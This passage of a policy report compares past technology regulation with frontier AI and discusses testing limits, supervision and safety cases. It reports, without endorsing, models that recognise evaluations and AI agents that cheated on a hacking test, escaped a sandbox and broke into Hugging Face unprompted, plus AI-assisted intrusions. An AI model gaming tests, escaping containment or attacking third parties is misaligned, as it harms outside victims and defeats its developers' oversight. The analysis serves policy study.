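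The delay gave scientists time to learn that the danger was smaller than they had feared. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and in 1981 it exempted experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium E. coli that about 80 percent of studies used. *Scientific slop*, a critique of AI's effects on genomics, blames competitive pressure for the loss of most of the original restrictions. Competition may have made scientists impatient, but the National Library of Medicine notes that no experiment with E. coli had produced harmful effects and that three decades of research had not accidentally created a new epidemic germ.

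Early action was possible because the research took place in a few laboratories, most of which depended on one funder. The scientists also had a selfish reason to restrain themselves. Paul Berg, one of their leaders, later wrote that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as *Trust in Science* reports. Frontier AI developers may have a similar motive, but investors and customers fund them, so no agency can make them follow guidelines by threatening to withhold a grant.

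This case gives some support to the view that lighter rules suit AI. Congress never passed a general law, and flexible guidelines were enough. But biologists could relax the guidelines safely because experience showed that the risk was low. Early experience with frontier AI is less reassuring, because AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems during tests.

### The internet and software

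Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Talking Points Memo's *Behind the Misguided Bipartisan Push to Muzzle Free Speech Online*, which defends the law, explains that Congress thought the benefits of more speech outweighed the harm, and that whoever wrote something harmful should be held responsible for it. Companies could therefore gain billions of users without checking what each one posted.

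Politicians in both parties now want to change the law, but they disagree about how. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* explains that many Democrats want platforms to remove more harassment and false information, while many Republicans complain that platforms remove too much. Congress is unlikely to amend the law unless a majority supports the same change. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reports that a Senate hearing in March 2026 showed little sign of agreement, nearly eight years after Congress last amended the law.

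Even protecting children, which almost everyone supports, has run into this problem. The House passed a package of online safety bills in June 2026 without a legal duty for platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The senators who wrote the Senate version, and who insist on that duty, called the package "dead on arrival", according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*. A narrower bill, to let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms, was still pending in the annual defence bill in mid-November, reports Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

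Courts have moved faster than Congress. Section 230 shields companies from liability for what users post, so plaintiffs have begun to sue over how companies design their products. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Meta also lost a case brought by New Mexico, which cost it $375 million in March and another $567 million in August, according to Jones in *US court rules Meta, other tech companies must face thousands of lawsuits*. Both companies said they would appeal.

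On 10 August a federal appeals court let more than 3,000 similar lawsuits continue, holding that Section 230 is a defence against liability and "not immunity from suit" (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). The court didn't decide whether the companies had done anything wrong. Masnick and Beadon complain in *section 230*, a collection of posts sympathetic to the law, that judges have steadily weakened it over the past three or four years. If the verdicts survive, social media companies will face serious liability about 30 years after Section 230 passed, but will still have no regulator that approves their products.

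AI developers may not have the same protection. Brad Carson, who runs an AI policy advocacy group, told the March hearing that an AI product writes its own answers, whereas a platform displays other people's posts. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026) reports his conclusion that developers could face lawsuits over what their products generate. If judges agree, AI developers could be held liable much sooner than Meta was.

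The history of computer security is a closer parallel to the incidents of summer 2026. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and within a day had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Morris was convicted under a 1986 computer fraud law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, says that policymakers dealt with individual incidents but left the underlying weaknesses alone. By the time businesses had moved onto the internet, the insecure design was very hard to change.

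Software makers have also limited their liability through contracts, which normally require customers to accept much of the risk before using a program. CSIS quotes two legal scholars who knew of no court that had treated an engineer's failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. Legislators had decades of costly security breaches to react to, but most caused financial losses or violations of privacy rather than deaths, and people usually blamed the hacker.

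### Chemicals, derivatives and supplements

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without new tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test one of them only if the agency already had evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and that evidence often didn't exist for untested chemicals.

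Banning a chemical was even harder. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer, and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal court overturned most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. By the time Congress rewrote the act in 2016, the EPA had used it to restrict only about five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. The new law made it easier to order tests and required the agency to rule on the safety of each new chemical before it goes on sale.

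Chemical makers supported the 2016 law partly because states had begun to restrict chemicals themselves and companies wanted uniform rules. Some people expect the same pressure to produce a federal law on AI. The chemicals law came 40 years after the original act, and in exchange for its support the industry got limits on what states could do.

Financial derivatives were lightly regulated for a shorter period. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Over-the-counter derivatives are agreed privately between two parties, so outsiders may know little about who owes what. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether these contracts needed more regulation. The Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve publicly objected that even asking could cast doubt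 on existing contracts. Congress then temporarily stopped her agency from acting.

In September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund with huge derivative positions, came so close to failure that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded a group of banks to rescue it with $3.6 billion. No depositor lost money, and despite the warning, Congress exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from regulation in 2000. The face value of these contracts grew from about $95 trillion that year to more than $670 trillion in mid-2008. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses from defaults but could not pay, and the government committed about $180 billion to keep it from collapsing. Congress brought most of the market under federal rules in 2010.

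Dietary supplements are an even better example of public support for light rules. In the early 1990s the FDA proposed stricter controls, and health food companies warned customers that they might lose their vitamins. Consumers flooded Congress with letters. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 let companies sell supplements without first proving them safe or effective, and left it to the FDA to prove a product dangerous.

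The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant in weight-loss products, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, after reports of many deaths, including that of a professional baseball player. One maker had received more than 13,000 complaints from customers and for years had not passed them on to the FDA, because no law required it to. Congress made companies report serious harm in 2006, but most supplements still need no approval. Like supplement makers, AI companies could find allies among their customers, because people who use chatbots every day would resent losing them.

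### Laws that keep a gap open

In all four of the late cases, Congress had passed a law that kept the gap in regulation open. Section 230 blocked lawsuits, the 1976 chemicals act required the regulator to produce evidence it could not easily get, the 2000 law removed most derivatives from regulators' oversight, and the 1994 law put the burden of proof on the FDA. Once such a law exists, its supporters only have to block changes, which is much easier in Congress than passing a new law.

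Frontier AI has no comparable federal statute yet. A federal law that replaced state rules with only light duties could become one, so its effects might outlast the politicians who wrote it. If Congress passed no law, the states could at least keep adding duties. But a weak federal law need not be permanent, since Congress strengthened its first laws on steamboats and medicines after later disasters.

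### Tobacco and oil

Companies can also delay regulation by withholding what they know. Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and oil to show how much this matters while a policy is still open to change. By the early 1950s scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1954 tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, although their private research supported the link. The companies then lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packets and against tougher proposals, such as a skull and crossbones in South Dakota. The federal government required the one-line warning from 1966, and this weak rule overrode state efforts to do more.

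Lawsuits eventually made the companies' documents public. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, 45 years after the surgeon general had formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer.

The oil industry received similar warnings about the climate. A report for the American Petroleum Institute in 1968 linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down these concerns, six months after an adviser had warned an industry task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". ExxonMobil also cast doubt on climate projections in public, though most of its own scientists' projections later proved accurate.

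Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI developers have the same motives as tobacco companies. Many developers publish safety frameworks and alarming test results. A developer that announces a dangerously capable model may also be advertising it, whereas a tobacco company had nothing to gain by admitting that cigarettes caused cancer. The comparison works better for facts that would only embarrass a developer, such as a careless test or a stolen model, because the developer may be the only one who knows about them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend independent checks as well as disclosure. The audits in Illinois's law are an example of such checks.

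Tobacco and oil are also hand-picked examples, since both industries are famous for deception. The same study gives much less space to seat belts, where the federal rule took nearly ten years of study and argument. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, despite opposition from carmakers. As late as 1984, 65 percent of Americans still opposed compulsory seat belt laws, so the public doesn't always have to be convinced before the government regulates.

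### Which technologies frontier AI resembles

A forecast for frontier AI depends heavily on which of these technologies it most resembles. Strict rules should arrive soon if it is like reactors and drugs, whereas a gap of several decades before such rules would be normal for something like the internet or software. Four features might decide which group it belongs with, and the table shows roughly how each technology scores on them.

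| Technology | Sudden, visible harm | Physical product | Few producers | Military value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, from the bomb | Yes | Yes | High | Licences from the start |
| Medicines | Yes | Yes | No | Low | Review before sale from 1938 |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Few laboratories at first | Some | Guidelines within three years, no general law |
| Online platforms | Disputed | No | A few large ones | Low | Shielded since 1996 |
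| Industrial chemicals | Mostly slow | Yes | No | Some | Weak law for 40 years |
| Derivatives | Yes, in 2008 | No | A few large dealers | None | Exempt for 10 years |
| Supplements | Scattered | Yes | No | None | Light rules since 1994 |
| Frontier AI | Not yet | No | Yes | High | Undecided |

Whether a technology is a physical product doesn't seem to affect how strictly it is regulated very much. Chemicals and supplements are physical and had light rules for decades, while derivatives exist only as contracts and came under strict rules after 2008. Whether a technology causes sudden harm fits the outcomes better. But four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and seven technologies are too few to test them all, so anyone who chose the features after seeing the outcomes could find some pattern.

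**Visible deaths.** Frontier AI scores low so far, because the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Voters may be most aware of the harm chatbots do to children, but the bills on chatbots and AI toys that a Senate committee approved in August 2026 wouldn't stop the release of a dangerous model. The score could rise in a day if a model helped someone shut down hospitals or spread a disease. The deaths would be sudden and people could trace them to a company, unlike the slow illnesses that many chemicals cause.

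**Physical product.** A model is a file that people can copy, which makes it harder to control than a reactor. But training one takes a large data centre, and most customers use the best models on the developer's computers. That is why Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 in an evening. Nobody could do that with a model whose weights were already on thousands of private machines.

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an agency could supervise them with a small staff. That makes regulation practical but not necessarily likely. A few large banks dominated derivatives too, and because each had a great deal at stake, they were well placed to resist new rules. The agency would also have more companies to supervise if models slightly behind the frontier became dangerous enough to need oversight.

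**Military value.** Frontier AI has high military value, but governments can react to that in opposite ways. The United States kept nuclear technology to itself in 1946 because it was useful in war, then rushed to bring companies into the industry in 1954 because it feared losing a race. The internet also grew out of a military project and ended up with light rules. Officials are therefore likely to take an interest in AI, but they may care more about who has access to a model than about whether it is safe.

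*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, lists further differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and is developing quickly in ways that are hard to predict, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because the differences can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The comparison helps more in predicting what governments might try than when they will act.

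No technology in the table matches frontier AI on all four features. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few producers and is militarily important, but like the internet, it isn't a physical product and has not yet caused a visible disaster. These similarities suggest that the government could regulate it easily but is not yet under enough pressure to do so.

A forecast can depend more on the choice of comparison than on anything else. Suppose the chance of strict federal rules within ten years is 80 percent if frontier AI behaves like reactors and drugs, and 20 percent if it behaves like the internet. Someone who thinks both equally likely should put the chance at 50 percent (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20), while someone who is 70 percent confident in the internet comparison should put it at 38 percent (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20). A disaster with many victims would make the comparison with drugs much more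 convincing, so both people would have to raise their estimates.

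## Whether frontier AI can be tested and licensed like a drug or a reactor

A disaster might persuade Congress to regulate frontier AI like medicines, but officials would still need a way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Without one, AI could stay more lightly regulated even after the politics had changed. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what makes drug approval workable. Carpenter, a political scientist, also co-wrote the study of the 1938 drug law.

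In their account, prior approval combines compulsory testing with a veto. Each would be weak alone, since a company could ignore tests that had no consequences, and officials with a veto but no evidence would be guessing. A company that hopes to bring more products to the same officials also has a reason to test carefully and keep their trust.

The system depends on six conditions. Officials must be able to identify the product and the companies that make it, and to observe both development and testing. The tests must measure the risk, and the industry must be manageable. Carpenter and Ezell doubted in 2024 that frontier AI met these conditions, but thought it might later.

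### The product and the companies

The FDA regulates a molecule, which is the same for every patient, so researchers can pool trial results. But a frontier model's developer can change its behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), rewriting its standing instructions, or giving it a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

A test of the model alone may therefore reveal little about the product that people use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on one measure and made no difference to another. If results depend on the combination, an official would have to test 100 products to cover five models and 20 scaffolds.

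A law could require fresh approval only for major changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are major. A low threshold would require a new application every time a company adjusted a model, while a high one would let through a small change that made a model dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much risk, whereas thieves can steal an unreleased model, so officials might have to approve training as well as sale.

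Frontier AI most resembles medicines in how easily officials can identify the companies. A drug company puts its name on the application and usually on a patent. Training a frontier model costs so much that its developer is also easy to identify. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of such firms in the United States at five to ten.

The companies that build products on these models are harder to manage. They may add or remove safeguards without the expertise or model access needed to test the result. Doctors control who takes the most powerful drugs, and insurers are reluctant to pay for unapproved ones, but AI has no comparable profession between the developer and the user.

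### What a clean test can prove

Measurement may be the most serious obstacle. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. They look for liver damage, for example, because many drugs can cause it and doctors have measured it for decades. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, let alone a probability for each. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that came before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

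Even when officials know exactly which failure to look for, they need an enormous number of tests to rule out a rare one. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5 percent when np is about 3. After n clean trials, officials can therefore be 95 percent confident that

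failure rate < 3/n.

Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million trials without a failure. The table applies the formula to a model that handles 10 million requests a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
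| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |

Drug trials have the same limit. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can conclude only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. The FDA can accept this uncertainty because the harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, and doctors report the cases they see. But a single failure of a frontier model could hurt many people who had never used it.

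A regulator might also want more than 95 percent confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who initially thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. That regulator would need 915 clean tests to rule out a harm that occurs once in 100 uses, 9,204 for one that occurs once in 1,000, and 92,097 for one that occurs once in 10,000. According to the paper, developers can easily run 915 tests today, but not 92,097.

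AI does have one advantage over drugs and aircraft in testing, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each trial takes an hour, 10,000 copies can finish 3 million trials in twelve and a half days. Checking the results is harder, because a person who spent a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The developer would probably have another AI model do it. If that model missed half the failures, the developer would need twice as many trials.

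The trials must also be independent. Suppose a company writes 3,000 questions and generates 1,000 slight variations of each. If the model responds the same way to every variation of a question, the 3 million runs count as only 3,000 trials, and they show a failure rate below one in 1,000 rather than one in a million.

Developers' published results often don't fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines reports of zero or almost zero events. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. If a company reports 0 percent without giving the number of trials or a rule for rounding, readers can't be sure that no events occurred.

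Statisticians can sometimes put an upper bound on the chance of encountering a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers stop once the chance that the next input will produce a new kind of failure falls below a chosen limit. In its simplest form, the guarantee assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the same source. Without any assumptions, the only limit a tester could promise in advance would be 100 percent, because the failures might be spread over countless very rare cases. Attackers are a problem for any such method because they search for an input that works instead of picking inputs at random.

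By the same arithmetic, aircraft makers would need three billion flight hours without a failure to prove their one-in-a-billion figure, so they calculate it from the failure rates of known parts instead. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier model, because nobody understands how one works well enough to list the parts that could fail.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and made the engine run cleaner until it was over. An AI model might do something similar without anyone having programmed it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, drawing on a collection of 746. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like about 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared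 with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same companies' older ones.

The experiment measured whether models can spot a test, not whether they behave better when they do. The evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) put models in charge of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on behaviour.

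*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

If recognising a test does change a model's behaviour, clean runs are weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 3 million clean runs, only 300,000 show how it acts when it does not recognise the test, so officials can conclude only that its failure rate in real use is below one in 100,000. If it recognised every test, no number of clean runs would show that it was safe in real use, because recognition would account for all of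 them.

Researchers may be able to get round this by adjusting a model's internal signals during a test. Hua and colleagues, whose experiment the same paper describes, trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then used such adjustments to make it behave as it would with real users. Officials would need access to a model's weights to use this method, and developers guard those closely.

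### What officials can see

A drug company can't easily hide a trial, because it must file with the FDA before it starts and needs hospitals, doctors and patients to take part. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers with no outsider present, and if it doesn't report a bad result, nobody else may find out. Even the FDA doesn't get every study it asks for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised five years earlier.

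*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two times external evaluators worked inside a frontier developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The visits revealed things that outside tests would have missed, but they took place by agreement, whereas a nuclear inspector has a legal right to enter.

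Officials could observe a frontier model's development more easily than its testing. A large training run needs a big data centre, and the owner of the computers could report it. But the owner would be unlikely to notice a little fine-tuning, or a company's use of an unreleased model in its own offices. Development abroad is also difficult to regulate, because Americans can use a foreign model over the internet, whereas a drug approved in another country can't be sold in American pharmacies without the FDA's permission.

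### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company that makes the product, which avoids having to define the product itself. (Ball joined the White House science office after they wrote the paper.) Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties would cover everything risky it does, including how it guards technical secrets, watches for sabotage by employees and uses unreleased models. Officials wouldn't need to decide whether an update counts as a new model, because the company would report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

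They would rather base the trigger on spending than on training compute, because compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time to think about a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations in training. With a compute trigger, lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count the operations used in failed training runs, or those used by one model to write training material for another. If the law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, companies would have a reason not to look for them.

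California has gone part of the way by using revenue as well as compute.

A developer might try to avoid the rules by splitting into smaller companies. Banking law already deals with this by looking at who controls them, and with so few developers a split would be obvious. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Their proposal also leaves open how strict the rules should be, since the same trigger could bring in anything from a disclosure rule to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

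### Continuous supervision

Regulators could fill in those rules by supervising AI developers as they supervise banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes barring companies from training models above a compute threshold unless they accept supervision. Officials could read internal documents, question staff, sit in on meetings and decide when to intervene. They might begin with advice, but they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

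Supervision reduces the need for a decisive test before release. An examiner can check whether the company's monitoring works, ask why a manager overruled a warning, and come back the following week to see what has changed, all without having to prove that a model fails less than once in a million times. Supervision also covers the period before a model has customers. An official with access to OpenAI in July 2026 could have asked whether the test environment would contain the agents, though the official might not have thought to ask.

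Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent private evaluators work inside a company continuously, with the same access as its own safety staff, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The evaluators would take serious problems to the board and, as the practice matured, report any that remained unfixed to the government. Because they would be private, they could embarrass the company but couldn't order it to stop.

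The main objection to supervision is that it relies heavily on officials' judgment. Bank examiners can point to a capital ratio when they tell a bank to change its behaviour, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Wills concedes that supervisors might act arbitrarily and that companies might not know how to comply. He also worries that officials could become too deferential to the industry, and that hackers could target the agency to get companies' secrets. The agency could reduce the hacking risk by examining models on the company's premises instead of keeping copies.

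### Safety cases

Supervisors could ask a developer to explain in writing why its model is safe, in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer writes the case, and an independent reviewer looks for flaws. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing.

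In one example, the objective is a chance of less than one in 10 million per year that the system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No developer could show that by counting trials in which no such event occurred. The developer would instead argue that the model isn't capable of causing one. Experts would identify the abilities a model would need to do so, and evaluators would try to show that this model lacks them.

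This is easier to test than a very low failure rate. If a model can help design a biological weapon, skilled testers have a good chance of discovering that it can in far fewer than 3 million attempts, unless the model deliberately performs badly. The developer would also have to leave a margin for better scaffolds and further training, and write a new case once those improvements had used up that margin.

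Safety cases remove the need for a standard test, because each developer can choose the evidence that suits its model. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts specific rules with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be "safe and secure". Specific rules are easier to check but go out of date sooner. Officials can use safety cases to enforce the broad principles.

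Developers can argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm only while that is true. Claude Mythos Preview is already good at hacking, so Anthropic has to show instead that its safeguards will hold, or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurances of this kind for much more dangerous systems.

Critics in the industries that already use safety cases say that a long, technical document can create false confidence, because a good case is hard to write and a reviewer may not spot a bad one. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence that they do.

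### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes prior approval in stages over the model's life, much as the FAA approves a new aircraft. A developer planning to exceed a compute threshold would need permission to start training, and would have to submit a timetable and a forecast of the model's abilities. While officials monitored training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could offer it and which precautions had to continue.

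Officials would therefore know about a model before it existed, and could compare its abilities during training with the forecast. But they would still need a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment to test each one, and *Certified Safe* lists both needs among the five main challenges to its own plan. Another challenge is that a company might use a model internally without permission.

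Developers could also release a model in stages, as drug trials grow from dozens of patients to thousands. If 30,000 customers each gave a new model 100 tasks before its public release, it would be tried on 3 million real tasks rather than on artificial tests it might recognise. The trusted partners in the June executive order could serve as a first stage, but officials would need the power to block the next stage. Staged release also works only for failures that somebody notices and that do limited damage the first time.

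### Open-weight models

All of these proposals work best when the developer keeps the model on its own computers. The developer can then fix a fault for every customer at once or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. When the FDA withdraws a drug, pharmacies stop selling it and patients eventually run out, but a copied file lasts indefinitely. Users can also fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards, so the model people run may not be the one officials approved.

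Supervising the developer does little good after such a release, so effective regulation depends almost entirely on the decision to publish. Officials would have to base that decision on the most dangerous version a skilled user could produce. They could not reverse it later, as they could if they had provisionally approved a closed model.

A ban on all open models would be hard to justify, since many are harmless and outside researchers can study their workings in ways that closed models don't allow. A more selective rule, based on the inability argument, would let a company publish a model if evaluators had fine-tuned it, given it good scaffolds and still failed to get anything dangerous out of it. This test will become harder to pass as open models improve.

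An American law would also have little power over foreign publishers such as DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the model in the robot experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that if dangerous abilities spread widely, governments might consider strict controls on who may possess powerful models. But they say such controls would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

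### Oversight without a decisive test

If closing the regulatory gap means certifying each frontier model the way the FDA approves each drug, the gap will probably last for years, because today's tests can't supply comparable evidence.

Bank supervision shows that a government can control an industry tightly without such a certificate. The same approach could let officials refuse entry to frontier AI developers, inspect and investigate them, and order them to stop, which are four of the five powers officials hold over older industries. They could also prescribe tests, though these would be much less conclusive than a drug trial. This oversight would differ in kind from the FDA's but would not necessarily be weaker, at least for closed models.

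Good tests don't have to come before the law, either. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards for drug trials developed together with pharmacology and statistics, and Congress required approval before sale decades before those standards took their modern form. Giving regulators the power to block AI models could similarly push companies to pay for better tests. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that learning gradually is riskier when the worst accidents may be hard to recover from. Congress could strengthen the drug law after the 1937 poisonings because the harm, though terrible, was limited.

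Frontier AI is hard to test, which is a good reason to expect no exact copy of the FDA for it. But that doesn't explain why American officials have no legal right to inspect a frontier developer. Congress could grant that right before anyone invents a better test, and if Congress doesn't, the reasons will be political rather than technical.

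## Whether incidents and elections produce AI law

In other industries, strict laws often followed an accident that made an existing proposal look urgent, or an election that changed who could pass it. Frontier AI had both in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and in November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. The year is an imperfect test of whether harm leads to rules, because the attack injured nobody and the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. But it shows how officials reacted, what they proposed and how many votes they still need.

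### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was about to release widely, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. It had turned off safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was meant to have no internet access.

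The agents cheated on the test by looking for the answers instead of solving the problems. Around 9 July they broke out of the sandbox and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems without being told to. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls this the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish.

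Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. According to Covino and colleagues, OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, two or three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. Anthropic then searched its records and found three similar incidents, and Meta disclosed another case on 6 August.

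### Why the law may not have required a report

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose any of this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. Only California's were in force in July, but all three states define a reportable incident the same way, so the other two laws would not have added a duty to disclose. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and the lowest threshold is a bodily injury.

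The fourth category covers deception by a model, and an incident must meet three conditions at once:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round its controls. The agents cheated, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote, public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide it.
- This must have happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The attack probably meets this condition, since OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and had not planned a real attack on another company.
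- The incident must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the attack hurt nobody and did limited financial damage.

Covino and colleagues also think the attack probably fell below the thresholds. Even if it had met them, OpenAI would have had to give the state little more than a summary.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company must investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, although the report is meant to start the investigation. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or expose a security failure. A company could send a short notice at first and the details once it had dealt with the emergency. They also point out that when disclosure is voluntary, a company that describes its accident attracts more scrutiny than one that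 keeps quiet.

### Earlier incidents that changed little

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on the political reaction, lists several other AI incidents that had done more damage but drawn much less attention. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate most of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum computing and cloud services.

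Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. The stolen data included domestic violence victims' records. In a related breach of a water utility, Claude identified the systems that control the physical equipment and planned a way into them, although the attackers had not been targeting those systems.

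| Incident | Human direction | Harm | Who publicised it | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, reported November 2025 | Yes, though AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work | Several successful intrusions | Anthropic | A shared hearing |
| Mexican agencies, from December 2025 | Yes, though AI did about 75 percent | Hundreds of millions of records stolen | Security firms | Very little |
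| Sandbox escape by Claude Mythos Preview, reported April 2026 | A simulated user told it to escape | No outside victim | Anthropic, in a 244-page document | Very little to the escape itself |
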